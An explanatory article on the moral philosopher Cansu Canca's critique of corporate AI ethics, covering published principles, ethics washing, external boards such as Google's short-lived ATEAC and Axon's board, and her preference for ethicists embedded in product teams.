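# Cansu Canca on AI ethics boards, ethics washing and ethicists in product teams

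## Who is Cansu Canca, and what is the dispute about corporate AI ethics?

Cansu Canca is a moral philosopher who advises companies and public bodies on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She founded AI Ethics Lab, a consulting and research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and directs the Responsible AI Practice at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI in Boston. She trained in applied ethics, the study of what people should do in particular practical cases.

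Over the past decade, many large technology companies have responded to public worry about AI with some mix of published principles, advisory boards and ethics offices. The dispute is about whether these measures change what the companies build. Canca thinks companies rely too heavily on lists of principles and on boards, and often treat ethics as public relations. She wants trained ethicists to work beside the people who design the systems. Some critics doubt that ethicists employed by a company can change much. Canca's own record also complicates her position, because she has co-chaired an external ethics board since 2022.

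### From health ethics to AI

Canca told the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos in 2023 that she had worked in health ethics for more than fifteen years. According to AI Ethics Lab, she has held a full-time post at the University of Hong Kong and research posts at Harvard's law, medical and public health schools, the National University of Singapore, Osaka University and the World Health Organization.

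Canca turned to AI around 2016. Her university's medical school had many health technologies that used AI, and she and her fellow bioethicists were studying them from the patient's and the physician's perspectives. Nobody in the group was examining the technology itself, where designers had already made value judgements. For instance, the designers of a program that ranks patients for a scarce treatment must choose, perhaps without noticing, how much priority to give the sickest patients and how much to give those most likely to recover. An ethicist who studies only the conversation between doctor and patient will miss that choice.

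Canca had assumed that other ethicists were already dealing with the ethics of AI. In a July 2024 Northeastern University profile, *What do corporations need to ethically implement AI?*, she recalls finding lawyers and AI scientists at work on it, but no group that approached it from philosophy and in collaboration with industry. So she started AI Ethics Lab, which became active in 2017 and developed a method called PiE ("puzzle-solving in ethics"). In Building AI Boston's podcast episode *The Ethical AI Puzzle with guest Cansu Canca* (11 March 2026), she says that when she first approached companies, she had to explain what AI ethics was. She also traces the Lab's working style to public health, since developers about to release a system cannot wait years for a philosopher's answer, just as officials in an epidemic cannot wait for the best possible model.

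Northeastern later asked her to build something similar there. Canca was the institute's AI ethics lead when the university set up its AI Ethics Advisory Board of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, and she became the board's co-chair. Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy* (2022) reported the launch in August 2022. She has since become director of the Responsible AI Practice, and still held that post in February 2026, when she hosted Northeastern University's workshop *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). Outside the university, she has advised the United Nations and Interpol on a toolkit for police forces that use AI.

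### What Canca sells, and where she has made her case

Both of Canca's organisations sell the kind of help she recommends. AI Ethics Lab offers companies needs assessments, analysis of particular products, strategies for recurring problems, and training. Its sales pitch to executives, *Leaders*, dismisses rival approaches as "well-known but ineffective models" that alienate developers with more policing, and says "We offer something better". Northeastern's brochure *Ready to Deploy AI Responsibly?* (2025) advertises audits, governance tools and on-demand advice from the advisory board.

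Canca therefore stands to gain when a company decides that a page of principles is not enough. But she also has a commercial interest in principles and boards. Northeastern markets a board as well as consultants, and the services in AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* include writing a client's principles, training its ethics staff and setting up an "ethics strategy board", as well as sessions in which ethics experts join the developers. These interests don't make her arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give little weight to the Lab's own account of how well its method works, and more to arguments that a reader can check and to studies by people with nothing to sell.

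Canca told Building AI Boston that a university lets experts think about these questions impartially, without a product to make money from. This is truer of a philosophy department than of a consulting practice inside a university.

Canca makes her case against current corporate practice in two short articles and a series of interviews. The first article appeared in Forbes in March 2019. Its central question, according to AI Ethics Lab's notice of it, *A New Model for AI Ethics in R&D*, is what an effective model for building ethics into AI research and development would be. In *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, a column in the December issue of Communications of the ACM, Canca (2020) sorted the principles that organisations had published and asked how developers could use them. She gave interviews in 2022, when Northeastern launched its board, and again in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025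 she appeared on a business podcast that, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Navigating the Ethical Challenges for Responsible AI* (2025), covered the difference between having an ethics board and having ethicists and developers collaborate.

By March 2026 Canca's complaint had barely changed. She told Building AI Boston that most companies still have a five-person committee that meets every two months and a one-page policy that amounts to "be good".

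### One loan model, four ways of handling it

On the same programme, Canca used the example of a bank that wants an AI system to decide who gets a loan. The bank aims to find every customer who qualifies. But its past records contain biases about race and gender, and some groups hardly appear in them because they never had access to a bank. A model trained on those records will turn away people who would have repaid.

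Suppose the finished model gives every applicant a score, the bank applies the same cut-off to all of them, and 60 of every 100 men get a loan but only 45 of every 100 women. The bank has treated everyone alike in the sense that it used one cut-off. To approve men and women at equal rates, it must use different cut-offs or change the model. Better data may close part of the gap, which would serve both the bank's profit and the applicants' interests. But greater accuracy will not remove any part of the gap that comes from real differences in income, which may themselves have unjust causes. Somebody then has to decide what fairness requires of a lender. As Canca told Northeastern University in 2024, definitions of fairness conflict, and a company's claim to have optimised for fairness means nothing until it has chosen a definition.

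The easiest thing the bank can do is publish AI principles, a list of values that it says will guide its work. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent lists, of which 2 appeared in 2014 and 16 in 2018, and Canca counted more than 100 by 2020. Microsoft, Google and IBM all have them. A typical principle is "AI systems should treat all people fairly". That would give the bank's developers a reason to worry about the 60 and the 45, and would give customers something to quote back at the bank, but it would not specify which kind of fairness to aim for. The principles might also conflict. To check how the model treats women, the bank has to know which applicants are women, and a principle of privacy may count against collecting that information.

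An external ethics board is a group of people from outside the company who advise it on ethical questions or rule on them. The bank's managers would send the loan model to the board, and its members would discuss whether the gap is acceptable. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a board could interpret a company's principles case by case, and that its interpretations would reduce risk more if the company had to follow them. If the board's advice isn't binding, the bank can ignore it and launch the model on Monday. The board also sees only what the bank sends it, usually when the model is nearly finished.

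The bank could instead set up an internal ethics team of employees who advise on or set its ethical policies. Microsoft has such a team, the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules and governance processes, according to a company statement quoted in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022). The bank's team might write a rule that no lending model goes live until its developers have compared approval rates between groups and explained any gap. The rule would cover every model the bank builds, which a board that meets a few times a year could not do. The rule's force would depend on whether the team can delay a launch that a more powerful department wants.

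Canca prefers an embedded ethicist, a person trained in ethics who works with a project team, as an employee or a consultant, while it develops the product. Before the team built the model, the ethicist would ask which people the records leave out, what the model should predict, and whether the bank means to equalise treatment or outcomes. The team would then use the answers to choose its data and design. Canca calls this "ethics by design". The obvious risk is that the ethicist depends on the team's goodwill or budget.

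A company can use all four at once, and some do.

### Ethics washing, and the name "responsible AI"

Ethics washing means presenting a company as ethical through statements, boards or offices that change little about what it builds. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. *Digital ethicswashing*, a review by Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), links the term's spread to 2019, when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it to the European Union's AI ethics guidelines after sitting on the panel that developed them. Canca is a founding editor of the journal that published the review.

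Writers define ethics washing differently. Schultz and colleagues apply the term to a company that creates an impression of ethical AI without any substantive ethical theory, argument or application, or without involving ethicists. By that definition, hiring a philosopher partly answers the charge, which suits Canca's remedy. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, focuses on whether ethics constrains a company's decisions. It describes washing as using ethics to help the company's reputation while product plans, release dates and partnerships determine what the company does. It also cites research finding that "ethics owners", the staff responsible for ethics inside companies, turned responsibility into process management. By this standard, a company can employ ethicists and still be ethics washing.

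The second standard is more useful because applying it requires looking at the product. The bank is ethics washing if it publishes a fairness principle, seats a professor on its board and launches the loan model without anyone examining the gap, however sincere the professor is. But if the board's questions lead developers to find better records and retrain the model, the bank is not ethics washing, even if it benefits from the good press.

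Canca makes a similar criticism. In a Q&A last updated in March 2025, she told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that industry had improved but that most companies still treat ethics as "almost like a part of communications and PR". She based this on her impression as a practitioner, rather than on measurement, that hiring and firing followed regulation and market perception.

Companies and universities now mostly speak of "responsible AI" where they used to speak of "AI ethics" or "ethical AI". Canca is wary of image-making, but she told the World Economic Forum that there were good reasons for this change. "Ethical AI" suggests that a system can itself act well or badly, which would require it to be a moral agent, something that acts with intention and can answer for what it does. In her view, the people who build and use current systems have duties, but the systems themselves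 are not moral agents, though she left open that a later one might be.

Canca does not think the new name, "responsible AI", is right either. In 2026 she pointed out that it does not mean that the AI has responsibilities, just as "ethical AI" does not mean that the AI has morals, and said that the field has no better shortcut.

### What AI ethics took from medicine

Canca argues that AI ethics copied its main tools, the list of principles and the committee, from biomedical research. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes how medicine acquired both after a series of abuses. Physicians had long run their own studies with little outside scrutiny. After the Second World War, the exposure of crimes that Nazi and Japanese officials had committed in the name of research led to the Nuremberg Code, which made the subject's voluntary consent essential.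 The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki followed in 1964. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described medical experiments that had put patients at undue risk, usually without telling them.

The Tuskegee study did more than any other case to change American practice. Its researchers followed the course of syphilis in Black men for 40 years with no outside evaluation and no safeguards for the participants. After the study came to light, a national commission drew up the Belmont Report, published in 1978, which has three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A year later the philosophers Tom Beauchamp, who had helped to write the report, and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which has four: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The two lists differ mostly in how they group the same ideas. As Canca explains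 in her 2020 article, Belmont's beneficence already included both a rule against doing harm and a rule about maximising benefits, and Beauchamp and Childress made avoiding harm a separate principle. Canca uses three principles in her scheme for AI. She takes the name "respect for autonomy" from the book and, like the report, keeps harm and benefit together under beneficence.

The Common Rule of 1991 gave these principles force in the United States by requiring researchers on federally sponsored projects to submit their plans to a review board, which must approve a study before it begins. The board has at least five members, one of them unaffiliated with the institution. It checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the researchers will choose subjects equitably and obtain informed consent. Researchers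 who skip the review may be charged with misconduct or have their publications retracted. By September 2019, the federal register listed 11,913 such boards.

The Common Rule would not normally apply to a bank testing a loan model. The bank has no federal research grant, and the rule covers only systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, which is not why a bank builds software. Companies borrowed the principles and the committee without the legal duty to obey the committee.

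One response is to give AI research its own review committees. Jordan, a scholar of public administration at Virginia Tech, proposed this in October 2019. His committees would be modelled chiefly on those that oversee work with recombinant DNA, and would scrutinise riskier projects more closely. The following month Canca gave a talk on the same idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, titled "IRBs for AI: An Unintelligent Choice", using the American abbreviation for institutional review boards.

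## When do AI principles guide a company, and when are they public relations?

In medicine, a review board can stop a study that breaches the profession's principles. Companies adopted similar principles without giving anyone that power, so the principles can guide developers only through their content. Canca objects that a typical list of principles names concerns without ranking them, so developers don't know what to do when two concerns conflict.

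In a 2020 article, Canca describes a team building an AI system to diagnose a dangerous and highly contagious disease. To train it, the team needs a large amount of personal data, which it cannot completely anonymise. Asking patients for proper consent would delay the project, and more people would catch the disease in the meantime. But using the records without consent would violate the patients' autonomy.

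A list that includes both autonomy and the prevention of harm doesn't help this team, which already knew that both matter. It needs to know how many infections, if any, would justify using the records without permission. *A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles* (Usta, Al-Qutub and colleagues, 2020), which accompanies an AI Ethics Lab tool that Canca helped to create, explains that principles condense rival moral theories, each of which offers a structured way to reach a decision. The principles keep the theories' main ideas and their disagreements, but provide no way to settle those disagreements.

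Canca would therefore call in an ethics expert to apply the theories directly. This has limited value because the expert still has to choose between theories that can disagree. A utilitarian, who judges an act by its total effect on well-being, would probably use the records, while a follower of Kant, who thinks we must never treat people merely as means, might refuse. The expert can still shrink the problem, for example by asking whether a smaller set of records would be enough, or whether patients could at least opt out. Canca accepts that even a full analysis sometimes leaves several acceptable options.

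### Core and instrumental principles

In Canca's view, most principles on a typical list matter only as means to something else, so many apparent conflicts between principles are not real dilemmas. She calls these instrumental principles and contrasts them with three core principles that protect things valuable for their own sake: respect for autonomy, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. Transparency is instrumental because its value lies in letting people understand and audit the systems that affect them. Accountability is also instrumental, since it serves justice by making somebody responsible and prevents harm through deterrence.

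The distinction matters because developers can substitute one means for another. Canca's example is explainability, which requires that people can understand how a system reaches its results. This is very important for a system that estimates risk to help judges set bail, because without an explanation neither the judge nor the defendant can engage with the estimate, and errors and biases are harder to find. A system that optimises a car's energy use can do without it, as long as the driver knows what the system does and whether it is safe, and the developers test it rigorously. If making the optimiser explainable would make it less accurate or less safe, Canca would give up the explanation.

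The same reasoning helps with the bank's conflict between protecting privacy and checking its loan model for bias. If privacy is a means, the bank can look for another way to achieve the same end. It could have a separate auditor hold the data on applicants' gender and give the bank only the approval rates for each group.

Usta and colleagues go too far in calling instrumental principles "interchangeable", because a substitute has to protect the same value for the same people. Testing a bail system on thousands of past cases may show that it is accurate on average, but it gives an individual defendant nothing to contest. Consent in the disease example is also an instrumental principle, yet Canca treats the case as a real dilemma, presumably because nothing else would protect the patients' autonomy in time. Whether a principle can be replaced therefore depends on the available alternatives,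 and a careless team could overlook this and drop consent because it is "only instrumental".

### What the Lab's count shows

AI Ethics Lab collected about 100 published sets of principles and sorted their contents under the core principles. Canca reports that about 25–30% of the principles concerned autonomy, 32–34% concerned harm and benefit, and 36–41% concerned justice. The proportions were similar across industries and regions, and she calls the picture "surprisingly balanced".

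The balance among the core principles depends partly on how other principles are sorted under them. AI Ethics Lab's key lists "explicability" under autonomy, harm, benefit and justice, and places transparency under different headings depending on its purpose. In the guide's first version, from February 2020, Usta and colleagues used four core principles, treating harm and benefit as separate. They gave slightly different ranges, 33–36% for harm and benefit together and 36–42% for justice. Canca attributes justice's lead to the breadth of the category, which covers equal treatment, equal opportunity and protection of the worst off.

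The percentages also measure how often a topic appears, which is a poor guide to how much a company will give up to honour it. They do support the more modest conclusion that the lists are largely the same, which makes it less impressive when a company announces one.

### How the Box works

Canca's team turned its scheme into the Box, a checklist for developers. AI Ethics Lab's manual, dated June 2020, lists 20 instrumental principles under the three core ones. For instance, consent and human control come under autonomy, accuracy and safety under harm and benefit, and non-discrimination and contestability under justice. The developer uses a slider to rate how well the technology meets each principle, or switches the slider off if the principle doesn't apply. Together, the ratings give a picture of the technology's ethical strengths and weaknesses.

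The manual uses a hiring algorithm as an example. A technology firm more than 20 years old wants to shortlist applicants automatically, and its human resources staff will read only the CVs that score above a threshold. The developers train the model on the firm's past hiring. They know that men have always dominated the firm's leadership, so they hide each applicant's gender from the model. The manual rates the system average on well-being and impact, but low on transparency, explainability and human control because neither the applicants nor the staff can see how it works. It also rates the system low on justice because the old data are probably biased against women, masking gender is unlikely to fix that, and applicants cannot appeal.

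The developer will give justice a low score only if they already know that a CV can still reveal gender after masking, through a women's college or a gap for maternity leave, and that a model can learn to penalise those. A developer who believed that masking had solved the problem would move the slider to "high". The Box is of some use because it makes the developer consider discrimination, but it can't correct a mistaken answer.

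Sorting a company's AI principles under the core ones can also expose gaps in its list. Usta and colleagues did this with Google's seven principles and found that only one, on privacy, served autonomy. They then applied the list to Duplex, a Google system announced in May 2018 that telephones businesses in a natural-sounding voice to book appointments. The outcry over Duplex arose because the person answering might not know the caller was a machine, a problem the privacy principle did not cover. They looked for other ways to protect autonomy and added transparency and the avoidance of deception. They call Google's error "completely avoidable", though they were writing after the outcry and knew what to look for.

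Once the ratings are in, the developers decide whether they can handle the problem themselves. If the weakness is in an instrumental principle, they can strengthen it or support it with another. For instance, the hiring team could add an appeals process. If improving the system on one core principle would make it worse on another, as in the disease example, Canca says the developers should bring in an ethics expert.

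This rule misses some hard cases. In the loan example, equal treatment favours keeping a single cut-off for everybody, while equal approval rates would require changing the cut-off or the model. Both are ideas of justice, so no two core principles conflict, and the developers have no reason under the rule to call an expert. Yet Canca told Northeastern University in 2024 that defining fairness is "a big theoretical question". The rule would work better if developers also called an expert when they disagreed about what a core principle meant.

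### Deciding in advance what comes first

Canca thinks a company's own principles can be useful in a way that a borrowed list can't, even if the lists are much alike. Sometimes the experts finish their analysis without finding one argument stronger than the rest. The developers or managers must then choose between equally permissible options. A company can prepare for this by recording in its principles which core value it puts first. The makers of the diagnostic system, for example, might have written that they will wait for consent when the arguments are evenly matched.

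A written priority keeps different teams consistent. More importantly, the company commits itself before it knows which answer will be cheaper in a given case. But a single ranking may suit some products and not others, and a manager who dislikes it can avoid applying it by denying that the arguments are evenly matched.

Still, this is the best test in Canca's work for telling guidance from publicity. A reader should be able to work out from the principles something the company will give up. The seven Google headings that Usta and colleagues reproduce, such as "Be socially beneficial" and "Be accountable to people", fail this test because they are not ranked by priority.

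### What Canca told Context

Canca said in an interview with Context that most companies treat ethics as a matter of communications and PR. The interview's introduction mentions an award that Mozilla announced in June 2024, so the interview was published then or later. The page is dated March 2025, but that date may belong to the website rather than to the interview.

When asked in that interview whether ethics washing had declined, she said that industry was doing better but was "absolutely not even close to doing great". Her account of bias there gives some support to her view that companies respond mainly to regulation and the market. She said developers have learned to be careful with facial recognition because its weaknesses are so well known, but they give much less attention to systems that rank or recommend jobs, courses and financial products. Such a system may not show a woman a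 well-paid job or a good credit card because of her gender or background, and she will never know what she missed. This difference in attention is what one would expect if companies mostly fix the problems that have already embarrassed them, but it could also arise if facial recognition were simply easier to test.

Canca thinks commercial motives can be useful. She told Northeastern University in July 2024 that markets move faster than policy and that investors could reward companies for better practices. If a bank examines its loan model only because a shareholder asked, the model still gets examined. But if the shareholder would be just as satisfied with a brochure, the bank could publish one and skip the examination.

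She also warned Context that people without a philosophical approach tend to look for a checklist of requirements to comply with so that they can get on with the innovation, which they see as the exciting part. But her own 2020 article describes the Box as "a simplified checklist". The Box differs from the checklists she criticises because it asks for degrees rather than ticks and has no passing score, and its manual describes it as "only the start of an ethics analysis". However, its design doesn't make anyone continue the analysis, so a team in a hurry can set the sliders, switch off the awkward ones and file the result.

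Similar tools have had mixed results. Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, surveyed 213 AI ethics tools and chose four to test, all checklists or questionnaires. They used these to guide 35 hours of interviews with the developers of four language models built for Portuguese. The tools helped the developers state general concerns about language models, but did not prompt them to consider idiomatic expressions or help them identify harms particular to Portuguese.

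The Box was not among the four, and the study doesn't show how a checklist performs at the design stage, because the developers had already built their models. But the Box's 20 principles are just as general, so I see no reason to expect it to catch what the others missed. The missing knowledge was also about a language and its speakers, and a philosopher without it might have missed the same harms.

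### Have principles changed how people build software?

The available studies suggest that AI principles mostly don't guide companies, though the evidence is weaker than people make it sound when they cite it. In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) counted more than 80 AI ethics guides by mid-2019 and pointed to the many news stories about questionable uses of AI that followed in 2020. They attributed this partly to the guides being too abstract to be of much practical use to designers. But these stories don't show that the guides had no effect, since there might have been more of them without the guides.

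Surveys of developers offer more direct evidence. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) reviews several. In one, practitioners reported that guidelines had very little effect and did not change professionals' behaviour. In other studies, developers cared about ethics personally or thought guidelines useful to their organisations, but did not take ethics into account when they built models.

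Hladikova and colleagues also built a more practical tool. In January 2024, they emailed a survey about it to 40 companies working on self-driving cars and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. Respondents said that ethics tended to come up late in a project, and several found even the new tool's language too general and wanted precise instructions and examples. Nine responses are too few to represent an industry, and people who answer a survey about ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Still, the requests for precise instructions fit Canca's complaint about vague principles.

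These studies mostly record what developers say about their work. A better test would be to compare products from similar teams, some with a set of principles and some without, to see whether the teams made different decisions.

### Principles that become law

Even if principles do little for the developers who read them, they may matter because lawmakers use them. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) gives an example. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission then based its proposed legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems on these requirements. Developers would have to meet those duties before deploying such a system in the European Union. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

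Metzinger, who sat on the panel, called these guidelines ethics washing. Stix acknowledges the complaints about industry influence and about the weakening of the group's "red lines", the uses of AI that it might have ruled out altogether. Even if Metzinger was right about the guidelines in 2019, they could still have shaped the law afterwards, because legislators needed a text to start from and this one was available.

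The example gives a company less reason to expect a similar effect from a page of principles on its website. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had appointed the European group, and the group took public comments on a draft. After publication, the Commission tested the accompanying assessment list through surveys and through day-long interviews with 50 companies or other organisations. Few other sets of principles have had a comparable effect, and Stix says that policy changes clearly traceable to them are rare.

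Stix also suggests that principles could help workers and unions decide what to demand, but describes no case in which they did. How much they would help depends on the wording. A developer at the bank who objects to the gap in approval rates could quote the principle that AI systems should treat all people fairly, and the managers could answer that a single cut-off is fair. The developer would have a much stronger case if the bank had specified which kind of fairness it meant, so a bank that wants its principles mainly for publicity has good reason to leave the term undefined.

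## What does Canca think is wrong with ethics boards, and why help to set one up?

Somebody has to interpret a principle that leaves "fair" undefined, and some companies give that job to a board. Canca objects to boards that work like medical review boards. AI Ethics Lab calls this approach "ethics policing" and says Canca's team developed the PiE method in 2018 to replace reviews and approvals with "ethics integration", in which ethicists and developers work on a problem together. Canca (2021) extended the objection from companies to universities and government agencies in *PiE Model*, the abstract of an online talk.

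The bank's loan model shows what can go wrong when a board reviews nearly finished work. The developers have already chosen the data and what the model will predict, so closing the gap between men's and women's approval rates may mean starting again. The board's members can't easily suggest another design because they weren't there when the team considered the alternatives. And developers who expect trouble will learn to describe their model in whatever way tends to get the board's approval.

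Canca also wants ethicists to look for good a system could do. According to AI Ethics Lab, PiE gives ethical opportunities the same importance as risks. A board that asks only whether to stop the loan model may never ask whether better records would let the bank lend to people it now turns away. This criticism is fair to some company boards but less fair to medical ones, which also consider a study's expected benefits. Even so, a medical board mostly reacts to the plan it is given, and although it can demand changes, nobody expects it to design a better study.

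Suspicion is sometimes warranted, though the word "policing" makes it sound like a fault. Medicine set up review boards because researchers had abused people who trusted them, and a company with a product to sell also has reasons to overlook harm. Working together is a good plan if the bank's developers haven't noticed the gap or don't know how to fix it, but if the managers know about it and want to launch anyway, somebody has to be able to stop them.

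### Google's nine-day council

Canca argued for integration in Forbes in March 2019, the same month Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Google dissolved the council on 4 April, so she can't have been responding to its collapse. She does not appear to have commented publicly on ATEAC since.

Google had published its AI principles in June 2018 and wanted outsiders' views on hard cases that arose under them, such as facial recognition. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named the council's eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. The council would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The members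 were unpaid, and Google could ignore their advice.

Two of the appointments immediately caused controversy. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed regulating carbon emissions and had argued against legal protection for LGBTQ people. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against Google supplying the US Air Force with AI to analyse drone images. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not "the right forum" for the work. By the afternoon of 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed a public letter objecting to the council's membership.

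Nearly 2,500 employees eventually called for James's removal. Google instead closed the whole council nine days after announcing it, explaining that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted".

Bryson thought this was a loss. Bryson (2019) writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the first meeting was to spend a whole day testing a facial recognition policy Google had drafted internally, and that the people she spoke to at Google seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. Google had told the members it wanted people who would criticise it bluntly but also listen and change their minds. Google had promised only to hear the criticism, so it is hard to know how much a day of it would have changed.

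ATEAC never met, so its collapse isn't evidence about the quality of a board's advice or whether a company would take it, although people often cite it as proof that ethics boards don't work. It is better evidence about appointments. Bryson's account shows that Google had criteria for choosing members, but the company's announcement didn't explain them, so employees had to guess why James was there.

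The council's cancellation is also evidence of who had power at Google. Employees with no formal role in the matter forced the company to act within days, which an advisory council could not have counted on doing. But the employees had little control over how Google acted. They asked it to remove one member, and it cancelled the whole council.

### Would a veto and a right of appeal satisfy everyone?

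After the collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one* asked experts in AI, technology and ethics what had gone wrong. Canca was not among them. Several of the experts wanted a stronger board. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, said boards needed "real oversight authority" and had to answer to the public. The philosopher Evan Selinger wanted strong powers and rules to hold the board itself to account. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said a board must be able to say no to projects.

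Canca objects to reviews and approvals, while these critics thought a board was useless unless it could withhold approval. Other contributors were closer to her view. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, complained that the council had only one philosopher and said that a company sincerely seeking ethical guidance needed "actual ethicists". Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that developers change all the time.

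The sharpest disagreement with Canca came from Meg Leta Jones, a technology scholar at Georgetown University, who wanted companies to face empowered opponents instead of "friendly in-house partnerships and handholding efforts". Jones and Canca have different companies in mind. Canca's approach suits a team that wants to treat applicants fairly but doesn't know how, and an opponent would be of little use there. If managers have decided not to bother with fairness, though, a partner can do little about it.

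If the bank gave its board a veto over the loan model and gave the developers a right of appeal, the board would have to write down its reasons for refusing. The developers might answer that the board had misread the figures, or that using a lower cut-off for women would break the law, and somebody else would decide. This would give Gregory the power to say no and protect the developers from the board's mistakes.

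A lot then depends on who hears the appeal. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests that a contract could let the company's directors override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority. But if the bank's directors hear the appeal, they may overturn the veto once enough money is at stake. A panel of other outsiders would be safer. The paper also says that a powerful ethics board needs oversight of its own, and raises the possibility of a central "meta oversight board" to oversee several such boards.

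None of this does much to address Canca's complaint, because an appeal comes even later than a review. The developers would still build the model first and defend it afterwards, only to two panels instead of one. To meet her objection, the board would have to get involved before there was anything to approve. One option in *How to design an AI ethics board* is to appoint "liaisons", board members who join particular teams or attend their meetings. A liaison could ask in the first week which people are missing from the bank's records. But somebody who has helped to design a model is a poor judge of it, so the liaison shouldn't vote on its release. The same board could then give a company early help and still have the power to veto a release.

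### How much does design decide?

The natural reply to Canca is that she is criticising badly designed boards. *How to design an AI ethics board* breaks the design into choices about a board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decisions and resources, and finds that most involve a trade-off. An external board can be more independent, but it depends on the company for much of its information. An internal board can get information more easily, but senior managers can disband it. A board that meets only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency that the company would prefer to keep quiet.

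Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had a board that avoided several of ATEAC's faults. Its 11 members received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. They met formally twice a year and had contact with the company in between. Outside staff did research and drafted reports for them, and the board published two annual reports. The board lasted three years. In 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine members resigned.

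So pay, staff and publicity did not give the board a say in the decision its members cared about most. A right to be consulted before any such announcement would have helped, and a veto would have helped more. Members could embarrass the company publicly by resigning, but only once.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board at an AI company that could make binding decisions, according to *How to design an AI ethics board*. It can overrule Meta on what content stays on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. But the board's binding decisions mostly concern individual posts, and these cost Meta far less than a ruling against a product would. Anthropic has since gone further in one respect by giving a trust special shares that let it elect some of the company's directors,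 though the trust doesn't review each product.

A company that breaks a binding contract may have to pay compensation, but the board usually can't force it to withdraw the product. According to the paper, most companies will probably resist giving a board this much power, and most of a board's value depends on its members and their willingness to pursue its purpose. Good design alone isn't enough, because timid members may never use a veto.

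To judge whether a company's ethics board is only symbolic, a reader can ask what would happen if the company abolished it. The board has some power if teams would have to stop because they needed its approval or because nobody else could answer their questions, and none if every project would carry on unchanged. Outsiders can also ask whether the board has ever refused a project, whether the developers complied, and who can dismiss its members. A company that advertises its board should be ready to answer, and silence would be a reason for suspicion, though not proof.

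This test has two weaknesses. A powerful board may use its power selectively, for example by waiving the review whenever a deadline is close. A board without power can still do some good if a developer happens to listen to it, which matters for judging Canca's own board because it has no formal power over anyone.

### The board that Canca co-chairs

Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI launched its AI Ethics Advisory Board on 28 July 2022. Canca co-chaired it with Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the institute's director of research. TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* reported that the board had 44 members and would meet twice a year. The board was to do most of its work between meetings.

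An organisation with a question sends in a request. The chairs can turn it down if they see a conflict of interest or have ethical concerns. If they accept, a few members with relevant expertise form a team, and the client pays a consulting fee for their time, as Campus Technology reported. For the loan model, the team might include a philosopher, a statistician and someone who knows consumer credit. Clients receive recommendations and then "they're on their own," Baeza-Yates told TechTarget, so the bank could do what it liked with the advice.

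"This is not a review board or a compliance board," Canca says in Northeastern University's *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*. She wanted its members to solve clients' questions and improve the technology, instead of "managing" the question for the client. Her main objection to ethics policing therefore doesn't apply to the board, since it can't withhold approval. It is a consultancy with a large pool of experts, so "board" is a slightly misleading name.

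Even somebody who would prefer to see ethicists inside product teams has a good reason to offer such a service. The Institute for Experiential AI's *AI Ethics Advisory Board*, a web page for potential clients, says that an in-house ethics team can be costly and hard to build. A small lender may not have enough work for a full-time philosopher, but it could pay for a few days of one's time. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that only large organisations tended to have AI ethics boards and that Northeastern's could widen access to expertise. A board that serves many clients can also apply what it learns from one case to the next.

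The board does less to solve the problem of distance from the developers. The client decides when to consult it, so a bank that waits until its model is nearly finished will still get a late review, although one without a veto. In 2026 Canca was still criticising companies whose committees met every two months. Her own full board was set up to meet less often than that, although the small teams don't have to wait for it.

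Some of the board's members seem to think better of committees than Canca does. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler had worked with the consulting firm Accenture on a guide to ethics committees for companies. They drew on the committees that oversee medical research on animals and humans, including some that only advise, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map*. Both then joined the board, as Northeastern's *John Basl, Ronald Sandler and Sina Fazelpour named as experts* reports. Their membership partly meets Lin's demand for trained ethicists. It also shows that a person can value research ethics committees and still work on a board with none of their powers.

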